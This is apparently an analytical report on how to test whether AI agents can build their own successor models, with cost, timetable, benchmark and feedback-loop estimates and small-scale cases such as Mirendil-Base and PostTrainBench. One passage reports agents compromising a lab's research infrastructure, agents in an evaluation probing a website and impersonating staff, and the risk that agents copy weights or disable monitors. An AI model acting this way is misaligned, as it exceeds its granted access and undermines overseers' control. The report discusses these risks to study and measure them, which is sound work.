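| Part of one arm | Lower figure | Higher figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
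| Final training run | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | Assumed |
| Experiments | $3.4 billion | $9.4 billion | MiniMax's and OpenAI's spending ratios |
| Agents and monitoring | $0.13 billion | $1.24 billion | October use, 500 researchers, 90 days, list prices |
| Total | $4.5 billion | $11.6 billion | |

The agents account for 3% of the lower total and 11% of the higher, so uncertainty about their cost matters much less than uncertainty about experiments. The spending ratios predate agents' heavy use of computing power, so the table probably double-counts little of their inference.

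OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). One arm would cost 9% to 23% of that.

The smallest useful experiment has two arms, the developer model and a rerun of the old recipe. If only the final runs have to match, the rerun adds $1 billion. If the total budgets have to match, the rerun costs as much as the first arm, and the two together cost between $9 billion and $23 billion. Running each arm twice, to see how much of the difference between them is luck, doubles the cost. The full experiment would run all five arms described earlier (the developer model, the rerun, a human team, a mixed team and the previous model) twice, each with a full budget. Even at the lower figure, that would cost $45 billion, nearly as much as OpenAI plans to spend on computing for the whole year.

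Beyond the financial cost, researchers in the human arm would have to give up their agents. OpenAI asked its staff what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These answers are opinions rather than measurements, but they suggest how unwelcome it would be to work in a control group without agents.

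An outside institute would have to rent its chips. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's stock-market prospectus, which describes an agreement for Anthropic to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two large data centres. Eight and a half months at that price would cost about $10.6 billion, in the same range as the cost of one arm. Building the capacity would cost more. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, although its owner could keep using it after the test.

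### The timetable

Experiments, pretraining, post-training and the final evaluation have to happen in that order. If the experiments take 90 days, pretraining 120 (close to the middle of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5), post-training 30 and evaluation 15, the test lasts 255 days, or about eight and a half months. The agent budget above covers only the first 90 days. If agents kept working at the median October rate until the end of the test, their cost would rise from $108 million to $306 million.

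More agents would not shorten the pretraining. Each batch of text adjusts the model's weights as the previous batch left them, so the adjustments must be computed in order. Extra chips can share the work within each batch, until exchanging results takes too much time or larger batches stop helping. Agents can't add chips, but they can prepare a more efficient method before the run and repair faults during it.

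In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's, would need at least 200,000 chips. If these were H100s working at 35% of their peak speed, the run would take 167 days. Doubling the number of chips would at best halve that time, but using twice as many agents would not change it.

Even if agents finished all the other steps instantly, the 255-day test would still take 120 days, so the greatest possible speedup is about 2.1 times. In practice, the experiments would still take time because the extra agents would have to wait for chips. OpenAI calls computing power a gating factor for research and says it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Extra agents help most when they make better use of each trial run, for instance by noticing a bug before the job starts or skipping an experiment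 whose answer is already in the logs.

Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It estimates that the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2, because a company planning a longer one would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. If the trend continues, frontier runs will reach this limit around May 2027, give or take about two years. A test with a run of that length would last about 13 months if the other steps stayed the same.

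Running the arms side by side saves time only if there are enough chips. Five simultaneous runs of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy a million chips. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025 (range 842,000 to 1.7 million), and it needed many of them to serve customers. Both chip fleets and training runs have grown since then. A company that had to split the arms into two rounds would wait 17 months for the comparison and have to keep the first round's findings out of the second.

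### Several generations

To study compounding, the experimenters need each successor to build the next one, so they can't run the generations in parallel. Three generations at 255 days each take 765 days, or about 25 months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows why this delay also matters for the feedback loop. In its model, τ is the time it takes for an improvement in capability to increase research productivity. A second quantity, called ρ here, compares the strength of that effect with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When ρ is above 1, a small gain grows from cycle to cycle.

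Faster research speeds up that growth, but only to a limit. As research throughput rises, the growth rate of the extra gain approaches

ln ρ ÷ τ

so the gain multiplies by at most ρ in each cycle. Take ρ = 1.5 and τ = 255 days. The extra gain needs at least 436 days to double, no matter how many agents are working. Halving τ to about 128 days would halve that time as well, which is why a shorter development cycle can be worth more than a larger workforce.

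A full generation probably overstates τ for a real company. Developers can give their agents better tools within days, or apply new post-training to an existing base model much faster than they could pretrain a new one. Staff can also use a new model internally before its release. A test that required fresh pretraining in every generation would leave out these shorter loops and might measure weaker feedback than the company experiences. The designer could let the developer model choose when to pretrain again, but this would make generations harder to compare.

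Distinguishing amplification from ordinary progress requires estimates of both feedback and difficulty over successive cycles. An experimenter who wants to study compounding and can afford either three short generations or one very large one should therefore choose the three short ones.

### Results about superseded models

Epoch AI found a median of about seven weeks between changes of leader in AI capability. At that rate, the leader would change about five times during a 255-day test. Each new leader may be only slightly better than the last, but a developer model chosen at the start is still unlikely to be among the best when the results appear.

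A test of this length that ended on 17 November 2026 would have begun on 7 March. By the end of that period, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI's estimate of its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours had doubled, from 23% in March to 46% in October. A finding that the March model could not build its successor would therefore not show whether the November models could.

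A failure goes out of date faster than a success. If the March model succeeded, later models from the same company could probably do so too, unless they were worse at some necessary part of the work or operated under tighter restrictions. If it failed, the result would become a weaker guide to current models with every release. A company that wants a warning should therefore run cheap tests often and save the full experiment for a model that has a good chance of passing. An old result is less of a problem for a designer who wants to measure the AI-attributable gain, because a careful estimate for an old model still gives one point on a trend.

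Replacing the developer model with a newer one halfway through would make the result more current but spoil the comparison. The cleaner solution is to save the project's state when the new model becomes available and start another arm from that point, with its own budget.

### What the cheaper designs give up

Using smaller models would make the test much cheaper. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of adjustable values in the network multiplied by the amount of training text. Cutting both to a tenth cuts compute to about a hundredth, so a $1 billion run would cost about $10 million. But the test would miss the faults that appear only on large clusters, and the difficulty of improving something that experts have already refined. METR (2026) warned in July that agents might solve "toy" problems well without being able to contribute to highly optimised frontier algorithms.

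**Scaling-law extrapolation.** A scaling law is a curve, fitted to training runs of several sizes, that predicts how a model's errors will fall as training compute grows. Instead of training the successor at full size, the experimenters could train small versions of the old and new recipes and extend both curves. A common form is

excess error = *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *C* is the training compute, and *a* and *b* are constants that the fit supplies for each recipe. Excess error is the part that more training could still remove. Runs at 0.1%, 1% and 10% of full size would use 11.1% of the computing power of one full run for each recipe.

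The danger is a small error in *b*. To take invented numbers, suppose that in a small run the new recipe does as well as the old one with half the computing power, an advantage of 2, and that *b* is 0.100 for the old recipe and 0.090 for the new one. When the runs are a thousand times larger, the advantage becomes 2 × 1,000^(−0.1), which is almost exactly 1, so the improvement has disappeared. A difference of 0.01 between the two slopes could easily go undetected in runs spread over a narrow range of sizes. The developer model might even create such a difference accidentally, by choosing changes that do best in its small trials.

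Extrapolation also works best for errors in predicting text, while the successor's value depends on what it can do after post-training. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700. They add that a fuller account would need to include practical capabilities and how gains vary with scale. Researchers who run an extrapolated test should at least publish their forecast before anybody trains the large model. If the company later uses the recipe, outsiders can check the forecast against the result.

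Skipping the final run would cut at least 120 days from the 255-day timetable but save proportionally less money. In the budget above, that run is only 9% to 22% of the cost of one arm, so the test would still be expensive unless the experiments were also scaled down.

**Stopping early.** The experimenters could compare the successor with the old recipe after a fifth of the pretraining, and abandon the run if the successor is clearly behind. If half of all attempts failed this check, the average cost of a final run would fall from $1 billion to $0.6 billion. Both runs need to shrink their adjustments to the model on the same schedule, because error often drops late in training as the adjustments get smaller. The experimenters should stop early only when the successor is behind, because a team that stops as soon as it looks good will tend to catch it at a lucky moment and overstate the gain.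 An abandoned run gets no post-training, so it can't show how the finished model would have performed.

One rerun of the old recipe can serve as the control for the developer model, the previous model and the mixed team, which avoids paying for two more reruns. But if that rerun happens to turn out worse than usual, all three will look better than they are. With equal, independent noise in every run, the errors in any two of these comparisons have a correlation of 0.5, so three positive results are weaker evidence than they would be with separate controls. Spending part of the savings on a second rerun would reduce the problem.

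A company could also use a model it has already built as the human control. This costs almost nothing, but the staff who built that model probably had AI help and a different budget, and they may have taken longer than the test allows. The comparison could show that the developer model matched the company's usual process, but not that it matched people working without AI.

A shared control compromises the test less than the other savings do, provided that the designer repeats the control run. Small models and extrapolation can't give a yes-or-no answer about whether AI can build a frontier model, because they leave out the part of the job that is in doubt.

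### What the company loses by running the test

A laboratory with spare chips could treat the test as a research expense, but one without them might also lose revenue. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Tom's Hardware reports that the company earned $2.08 in revenue for each dollar of computing in the second quarter of 2026. At that average, an arm costing $4.5 billion would displace $9.4 billion of revenue. The loss could be quite different, because the next dollar of computing may earn more or less than the average, and the chips might have gone to research anyway.

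Anthropic can't quickly buy enough computing capacity to end the shortage, because it contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It can buy short-term capacity when demand outruns supply, but that usually costs more. Its fleet is growing fast. Spending on computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. A test with a fixed budget would therefore take a smaller share of the fleet each year, but the budget for a frontier test has to grow as the frontier advances.

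Delaying the company's next model may be a stronger deterrent than the money. If the developer model built something the company could sell, sales would recover much of the test's cost. But a control arm would produce a model that nobody needs, so an executive looking for savings would cut it first. The company would then have a successor but no estimate of how much of the gain was due to the AI.

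The company would also have to give agents dangerous permissions, because building a successor without help requires them to edit training code, launch large jobs, move data and handle model weights. An agent with that access could copy the weights, disable a monitor or train unwanted behaviour into the successor. In a test of several generations, the damage would carry over to the model that develops the next one. Approval steps and isolated networks reduce the risk, but they also slow the work, and the approvals count as human help.

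In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI says that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that its reports on research acceleration do not mean it intends to pursue it. Outside evaluators face similar problems. Epoch AI reported that in October agents in another organisation's alignment evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data.

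A pause would also disturb the experiment. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the chips allocated to reinforcement-learning experiments with that class of model fell by 59.2% in a week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss. In a direct test, a pause could similarly take chips from one arm while another continued, so experimenters should decide in advance whether a safety halt stops every arm and how each arm gets its chips back. They should report an arm stopped for safety separately from one that failed to build a successor. Counting both as failures would understate the developer model's capability, and leaving the halted arm out of the results would overstate the safety of the process.

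## Reading the gain

Evaluators must judge how much better the successor is than its parent, the model it started from. They can compare benchmark scores, positions on the ECI, the length of the tasks each model can finish, or the computing power the old recipe would have needed to match the successor. These measures can give different results for the same pair of models. By 2026 all four had become harder to use, because a parent worth testing already passed most of the available tests.

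### Benchmark scores and the ECI

A benchmark score is the percentage of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. If the parent scores 97%, the successor can gain at most three percentage points, however much better it is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) observes that most benchmarks saturate in this way within years or even months. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best model scored about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

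Estimates lose precision well before a score reaches 100%. *A benchmark is a sensor* (2026) estimates a model's ECI from its score on Tier 4 alone. The margin of error is 0.75 points either way at a score of 50% and 4 points at 95%. The estimate uses a deliberately simple statistical model that assumes constant noise, an assumption that is least accurate at such high scores.

Solved questions may still provide some information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts a question as saturated when the three strongest reference models all get it right, then has judges examine the transcripts of correct answers. In a direct test, evaluators could similarly check whether the successor reasoned more soundly than its parent, though they would be relying on judges' opinions instead of an answer key.

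The ECI reduces the saturation problem by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind it:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ECI, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose ECI equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the numbers together, so it can compare models that took different tests. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and measures every other model relative to those two.

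The designer of a direct test can also use the formula to choose benchmarks. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 163 should score 97.6% on it, and a model at 166 should score 98.7%, a difference that a few flawed questions could hide. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 164.5, the two would score about 42% and 58%. The designer therefore has to find or write benchmarks with difficulties slightly above the parent's ECI before the experiment starts. Epoch AI also requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% before it includes a model, so a successor that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark would get no ECI.

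A single capability score hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark, and lower on one that uses images, than their overall capability predicted. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) separates several kinds of ability and finds that the best models reach the level of a skilled generalist at agentic work, while human experts still lead on fluid intelligence. The score also depends on the choice of benchmarks. In Ho and colleagues' method, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers stayed the same.

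### Time horizons and effective compute

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that this ties a model's ability to something people can interpret, and that the ECI gives this up to combine many benchmarks. Most readers learn more from being told that a model can do tasks that take a person ten hours than from being told that it scores 155 on the ECI.

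Unfortunately, the measure becomes unreliable at about the level where a frontier test would begin. METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) it called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the parent and the successor both exceed that limit, each result is "at least 16 hours" and the difference between them is unknown.

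Evaluators could estimate longer horizons from the ECI. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of the horizon. At that rate, a 3-point gain would make the horizon about 1.5 times as long. But this relationship was found among weaker models, and there are no reliable measurements to check whether it holds at longer horizons.

Effective compute measures the gain in computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as

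effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If a new recipe matches the old recipe's performance with half the computing power, its efficiency gain is 2. A run of the new recipe using 10²⁶ FLOP then has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Effective compute suits a direct test well because it measures the gains from better research and from more chips in the same unit.

Outsiders can only roughly estimate how fast efficiency improves. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. In an earlier paper, Ho and colleagues estimated 6 times a year, with a range from 1 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times by tracking the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. Much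 of the disagreement comes from poor data on training compute and different ways of fitting the trend. Better training data also counts towards efficiency, although many people think only of better algorithms.

An efficiency gain can also change with the size of the run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The important innovations they tested, by removing them from a small model, accounted for less than a factor of 10. Much of the rest appeared to come from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Anson Ho estimates from their results that this advantage is 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending that trend to frontier runs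 is a very long extrapolation.

An efficiency gain needs a stated scale and a stated baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that progress can look exponential when measured against one reference algorithm and nonexistent against another. They also found that improvements whose separate gains multiplied to 21.7 produced only a 7.9-fold gain when combined. Evaluators therefore can't calculate a successor's efficiency by multiplying the gains the developer model reported for each change. They have to compare the complete new training recipe with the complete old one, at full size.

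### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A parent scores 160 on the ECI. The experimenters rerun its recipe with twice the training compute and get a model that scores 163. The developer model, with the same compute for its final run, produces a successor that scores 166. A human team working without AI produces one that scores 168.

The raw performance delta is 166 − 160 = 6 points. The rerun gained 3 points without any new research, so the AI-attributable gain is 166 − 163 = 3. Human research added 168 − 163 = 5 points, and the developer model recovered 3 of those 5, or 60%.

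The rerun also provides a way to convert points into effective compute without relying on an outside estimate. Doubling the compute added 3 points. If that rate holds, every further 3 points corresponds to another doubling. The table below uses this rate to estimate effective compute and Epoch AI's five-point rule to estimate time horizons.

| Model | ECI | Effective compute (parent = 1) | Time horizon (parent = 1) |
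|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 160 | 1 | 1 |
| Rerun of the old recipe | 163 | 2 | 1.5 |
| AI-run successor | 166 | 4 | 2.3 |
| Human team's successor | 168 | 6.3 | 3.0 |

The developer model's research was worth as much as a second doubling of compute. It recovered 60% of the human contribution measured in ECI points, but 52% in time horizon and 46% in effective compute. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that the ECI and time horizons show essentially the same picture on different axes, and that equal differences on either one aren't necessarily equal differences in capability. The ranking of the four models is the same on every measure, so it is safer to report than any percentage.

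Suppose the successor's score varies by chance between repeated runs with the same developer, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two independent scores then has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 points, and a 95% interval for the AI-attributable gain is 3 ± 2.8, or 0.2 to 5.8. If the research had no effect, a difference of at least 3 points in either direction would appear in about one experiment in 30. The research probably helped, but the gain could be anything from trivial to almost the whole raw delta.

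The 60% figure is much less certain, because it divides one noisy difference by another. Its 95% interval runs from about 6% to 123%. The human team's lead of 2 points has an interval from −0.8 to 4.8, so the experiment doesn't show that people did better. Running every arm twice would narrow the interval for the AI-attributable gain to between 1.0 and 5.0, and running each four times would narrow it to between 1.6 and 4.4. But each arm costs billions of dollars, so few companies would pay for the repeat runs.

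Real ECI scores also contain measurement error. In a September 2026 table from Epoch AI, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points. If each score in the example had an independent error of that size in addition to the run-to-run noise, the gain would be about 3 ± 6, and the experiment would be largely inconclusive.

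This is probably too pessimistic, since models that take the same tests share some of the error in the tests' estimated difficulty. Evaluators should give every successor the same benchmarks and calculate an interval for the difference directly. They should also fix settings such as thinking effort. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that the ECI uses each model's best score on a benchmark across such settings. Picking the best of four equally good but noisy settings raises the expected score by about one standard deviation of the noise, so a successor tested in more settings than its rival would have an unfair advantage.

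A successor can be a real improvement on its parent and still fall behind the frontier. The frontier ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which amounts to almost 10 points over the 255 days estimated earlier for a test. If the parent was the world's best model at the start, the successor's score of 166 would be about 4 points below the new leader's at the end.

### Other results and their meaning

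The developer model might fail to produce a usable successor. The company would then keep using the parent, so one reasonable rule is to give a failed run the parent's score. If half the runs failed and received the parent's 160, and the rest reached 166, the average would be 163, the same as the rerun. The AI-attributable gain would be zero even though the successful runs were good, so the experimenters should publish the success rate beside the average. They should also find out which part of the work failed. If human engineers can train a good successor from the developer model's recipe, the research was sound and the weakness was in running the cluster.

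A successor that scores 163 is better than its parent but no better than the rerun. The company could truthfully announce that an AI had built a stronger model without human help, even though the gain came entirely from the additional chips. Keeping a frontier run going would still be impressive engineering by the developer model. The score would be only weak evidence that the research was worthless, because with one run in each arm, noise could easily hide a true gain of 2 points.

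Suppose instead that the developer model matches the human team's 168 but spends more. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research "automatable" only when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at an equal cost, so this result would not meet their definition. A fair comparison would be with what the human team could have achieved on the same budget. If the extra money would have paid for doubling the compute in their final run, they would have reached about 171, because a doubling is worth 3 points in this example. The result would still matter to a company that expects agents to get cheaper, because it would show that price was the main obstacle.

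Matching the human team in less time may be worth more than beating it by a point. At the frontier's recent pace, finishing three months early is worth about 3.5 ECI points to a company competing with others, and it also lets the successor start sooner on the next model. The experimenters need to check whether the developer model saved time by running fewer useless experiments, which it could probably do again, or simply because its budget gave it more chips at once.

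A gain on the tested skills with losses elsewhere is the hardest result to detect. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration since 2024 but cautions that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. Programming and mathematics suit reinforcement learning because a computer can mark the answers. A developer model trying to raise a score would have good reason to concentrate on them, and its successor might write worse, follow long conversations less well or give poorer advice.

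Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity would reveal some of this imbalance. For example, a model might score 160 in mathematics but only 155 overall. Detecting losses outside all the benchmarks would require giving the successor and its parent the same private tests of skills that the developer model had no reason to improve.

Such losses don't necessarily weaken the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which help the wider economy. The loop depends only on the narrow kind. A successor that was better at research but worse at writing could disappoint customers and still speed up development of the next generation.

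### When one gain would speed up the next

To put numbers on their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product of three quantities. They first combine human researchers, chips for experiments and chips for running agents into a single measure, research effort, which rises as models become more capable. Progress then accelerates with no growth in outside inputs when

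return to research × research boost × capability response > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The authors assume that both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. The capability response is the number of ECI points gained when effective compute rises by a factor of *e*, about 2.72. They put it at 6.5. The research boost is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and they have almost no direct evidence about its size. They therefore calculate how large it would have to be:

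research boost > 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Under these assumptions, each year better algorithms have added about 6.5 × ln 3 ≈ 7.1 ECI points while research effort tripled, so each new point took about 15% more effort than the last. If each point of capability raises research effort by 15% by itself, progress can continue at the same rate without more people or chips, and if it raises effort by more than that, progress accelerates.

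The 15% compounds with each point gained, because the authors define capability as the exponential of the ECI. A gain of 6 points therefore requires multiplying research productivity by 1.15⁶, or about 2.3. With the unrounded threshold, the factor is e^(6 ÷ 6.5), or about 2.5. Adding 15% six times would give 1.9, which is too low.

The authors estimate the present boost in the same way. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Studies had not clearly shown then that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported working about four times as productively with Claude. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). To meet the threshold, productivity would have had to rise by a factor of between 9 and 12 over those 16 points.

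Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it comes from engineers judging their own productivity. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Those gains would put the boost at 2% to 4% per point. Even an accurate figure for engineering would overstate the effect on research as a whole, because labour is only one input to research.

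However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. The authors believe the boost is increasing, and note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the boost had grown steadily from zero, the boost from the latest point would be about 17% with a fourfold gain, which is above the threshold, and about 9% with a twofold gain. The evidence suggests that the loop was below the threshold on average, but it is much weaker evidence about the newest models.

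Spending offers a rough check on the research boost. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, the boost equals the share of research spending used to run agents, multiplied by a number γ that compares better agents with more agents. Studies imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on agents to reach the threshold. At 0.15, even spending the whole budget on agents would fall slightly short. In the cost estimate given earlier, agents accounted for at most 11% of one arm, which would make the boost about 3% or less. But the estimates of γ are old, and agents' share of spending is growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

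The threshold is uncertain too. It equals the growth of research effort divided by the ECI points that better algorithms add each year. Ho and colleagues estimate faster growth in efficiency than the 3 times a year used here, but a weaker response to compute. Converted to the ECI scale, their figures also give about 7 points a year, so the threshold is almost the same. If better algorithms had produced all of the frontier's 14 points a year, the threshold would be about 8%, just below the estimated present boost, but growth in training compute must have produced some of those points. If research effort had quadrupled each year instead of tripling, the threshold would rise to about 19%.

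A loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it. The calculation assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, but results from Gundlach and colleagues cast doubt on this. If the benefits of new algorithms appear only in larger training runs, progress with a fixed number of chips would eventually stall. AI might also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced that process's compute use to zero, overall efficiency would at most double.

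In their note for METR, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the link between capability and research progress the most uncertain part of the model. They also say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because no possible bottleneck has overwhelming evidence behind it.

Waiting for the acceleration to appear in capability scores is a poor substitute for measuring that link. Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a simulated sudden doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but when they simulated steady progress, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. A loop can also pass its threshold before any acceleration is visible, as *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* found.

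Comparing two consecutive releases wouldn't settle the question either. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the 15% condition with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which they place one ECI point apart. Epoch AI's September table puts the gap at 1.8 points, which would raise the required improvement in research productivity from 15% to about 29%. The two models' 90% intervals overlap, so the true requirement could be well above or below either figure. A parent and successor 6 points apart would allow a better comparison, because the same error would be a smaller share of the gap.

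The performance gain in the worked example shows that a model can build a better model, but only a swap test between the parent and the successor would provide evidence about acceleration. If the successor is 1.3 times as productive, the boost is about 4% per point and the loop is well below the threshold. If it is three times as productive, the boost is about 20% per point and the loop is above the threshold. Productivity here means how much research effort the model can replace, so a successor that is three times as productive need not produce a gain three times as large.

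Half of the 6 points came from extra compute, and that half would not recur if the supply of chips stopped growing. To isolate the 3 points due to the AI's research, the experimenters could also compare how productive the AI-run successor and the rerun are as developers. The successor would have to be about 1.5 times as productive as the rerun to meet the same condition.

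## Training smaller models or one stage of a model

Test designers who can't spend billions of dollars can have the developer model train a small model, or give it one stage of the work and supply the rest. Both options keep the most useful feature of the direct test, which is that it ends with a trained model evaluators can score. Several teams ran experiments like this in 2026, but few had a good control arm, and in many the developer model trained something much weaker than itself, so the output wasn't really a successor.

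### Mirendil-Base

In October 2026 the start-up Mirendil announced Mirendil-Base, a model that predicts computer code. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026), one researcher built it in 3.5 months. Computing for research, small experiments and the final training run cost less than $10 million. Agents wrote more than 99% of the code and helped run experiments and fix faults, while the researcher chose which approaches to pursue and assessed the results. *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026) adds that the project began with an empty code repository and general-purpose open libraries such as PyTorch. The training data came from GitHub and the public web. Mirendil did not use synthetic data or distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output).

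Mirendil tested how well the model predicts code from seven repositories that appeared after its training. The score is cross-entropy in bits per byte, and lower is better.

| Model | Bits per byte | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 0.193 | Post-trained |
| Mirendil-Base | 0.222 | Base |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.242 | Post-trained |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.243 | Base |
| Nemotron-550B-Base | 0.247 | Base |

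With Mirendil-Base's predictions, a compression program could store a megabyte of this code in about 28 kilobytes, compared with 30 for DeepSeek's model and 24 for Kimi-K3. Post-training usually makes a model somewhat worse at predicting raw text, so the fairest comparisons are with DeepSeek's model and Nemotron, which were not post-trained. The comparison with GLM-5.3 makes Mirendil-Base look better than it should, and the comparison with Kimi-K3 probably understates Kimi-K3's lead. Mirendil-Base also specialises in code, while the other models use the same weights for much else.

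These are the company's own figures, and they measure only prediction. Nobody has yet shown that the model can fix a bug or complete a programming task, and Mirendil had only begun the model's post-training. The company also has a commercial interest in the result. Three weeks after the announcement, it raised $1 billion to automate AI research, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026). Its two lead founders came from Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research*.

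The larger gap is the lack of a control arm. The claim that agents wrote 99% of the code doesn't show how much worse the model would have been without them. Open-source pretraining software already exists, and a researcher who downloaded it might have reached a similar score with far less new code. Mirendil's low cost is also weak evidence of what its agents contributed. In September, Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) claimed that a base model trained for about $4 million beat every publicly available open base model at predicting text, and credited the company's own training recipe. The two costs aren't directly comparable, because Magic's appears to cover only the training, while Mirendil's includes the research. But if both claims are true, a few million dollars can now buy a strong base model.

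Mirendil could afford the missing comparison. The five-arm experiment described earlier, with every arm run twice, would cost at most $100 million in computing at this scale, compared with $45 billion at the frontier. The most informative single addition would be a second researcher with similar experience and the same data and chips, who could use existing open-source software but no agents. If that researcher's model were nearly as good, the agents would have saved labour, which would still matter to a small company, but they would not have improved the model.

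Under Anthropic's division of the work, Mirendil-Base tests engineering much more than research, because the researcher also decided which results to trust. Mirendil says it hasn't reached fully autonomous self-improvement.

### Post-training small models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a single stage of training a model. Each agent receives a small base model, one benchmark on which to raise its score, and ten hours on one H100 chip. The four base models have roughly 1.7 to 4 billion adjustable values each, and a full evaluation pairs every model with each of seven benchmarks, making 28 pairings. The agents could search the web but got no starter code, training data or human help. The rules forbade them to train on test questions, change the scoring software or submit a different model. A language model checked for violations, and a run that broke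 the rules received the base model's score.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma 3, a four-billion-parameter model from Google, to write short Python functions. The agent found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove anything resembling the test problems, and started training on 203,178 examples using a single chip. The job timed out after nearly six hours, with 38% of its steps finished. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, supplied a missing configuration file and got a working model, then trained once more on 30,000. The score rose from 0% to 37.3%, and running Opus as the agent cost $4.62. A short calculation at the start would have shown that the first job couldn't finish in time. The same mistake on a frontier training run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

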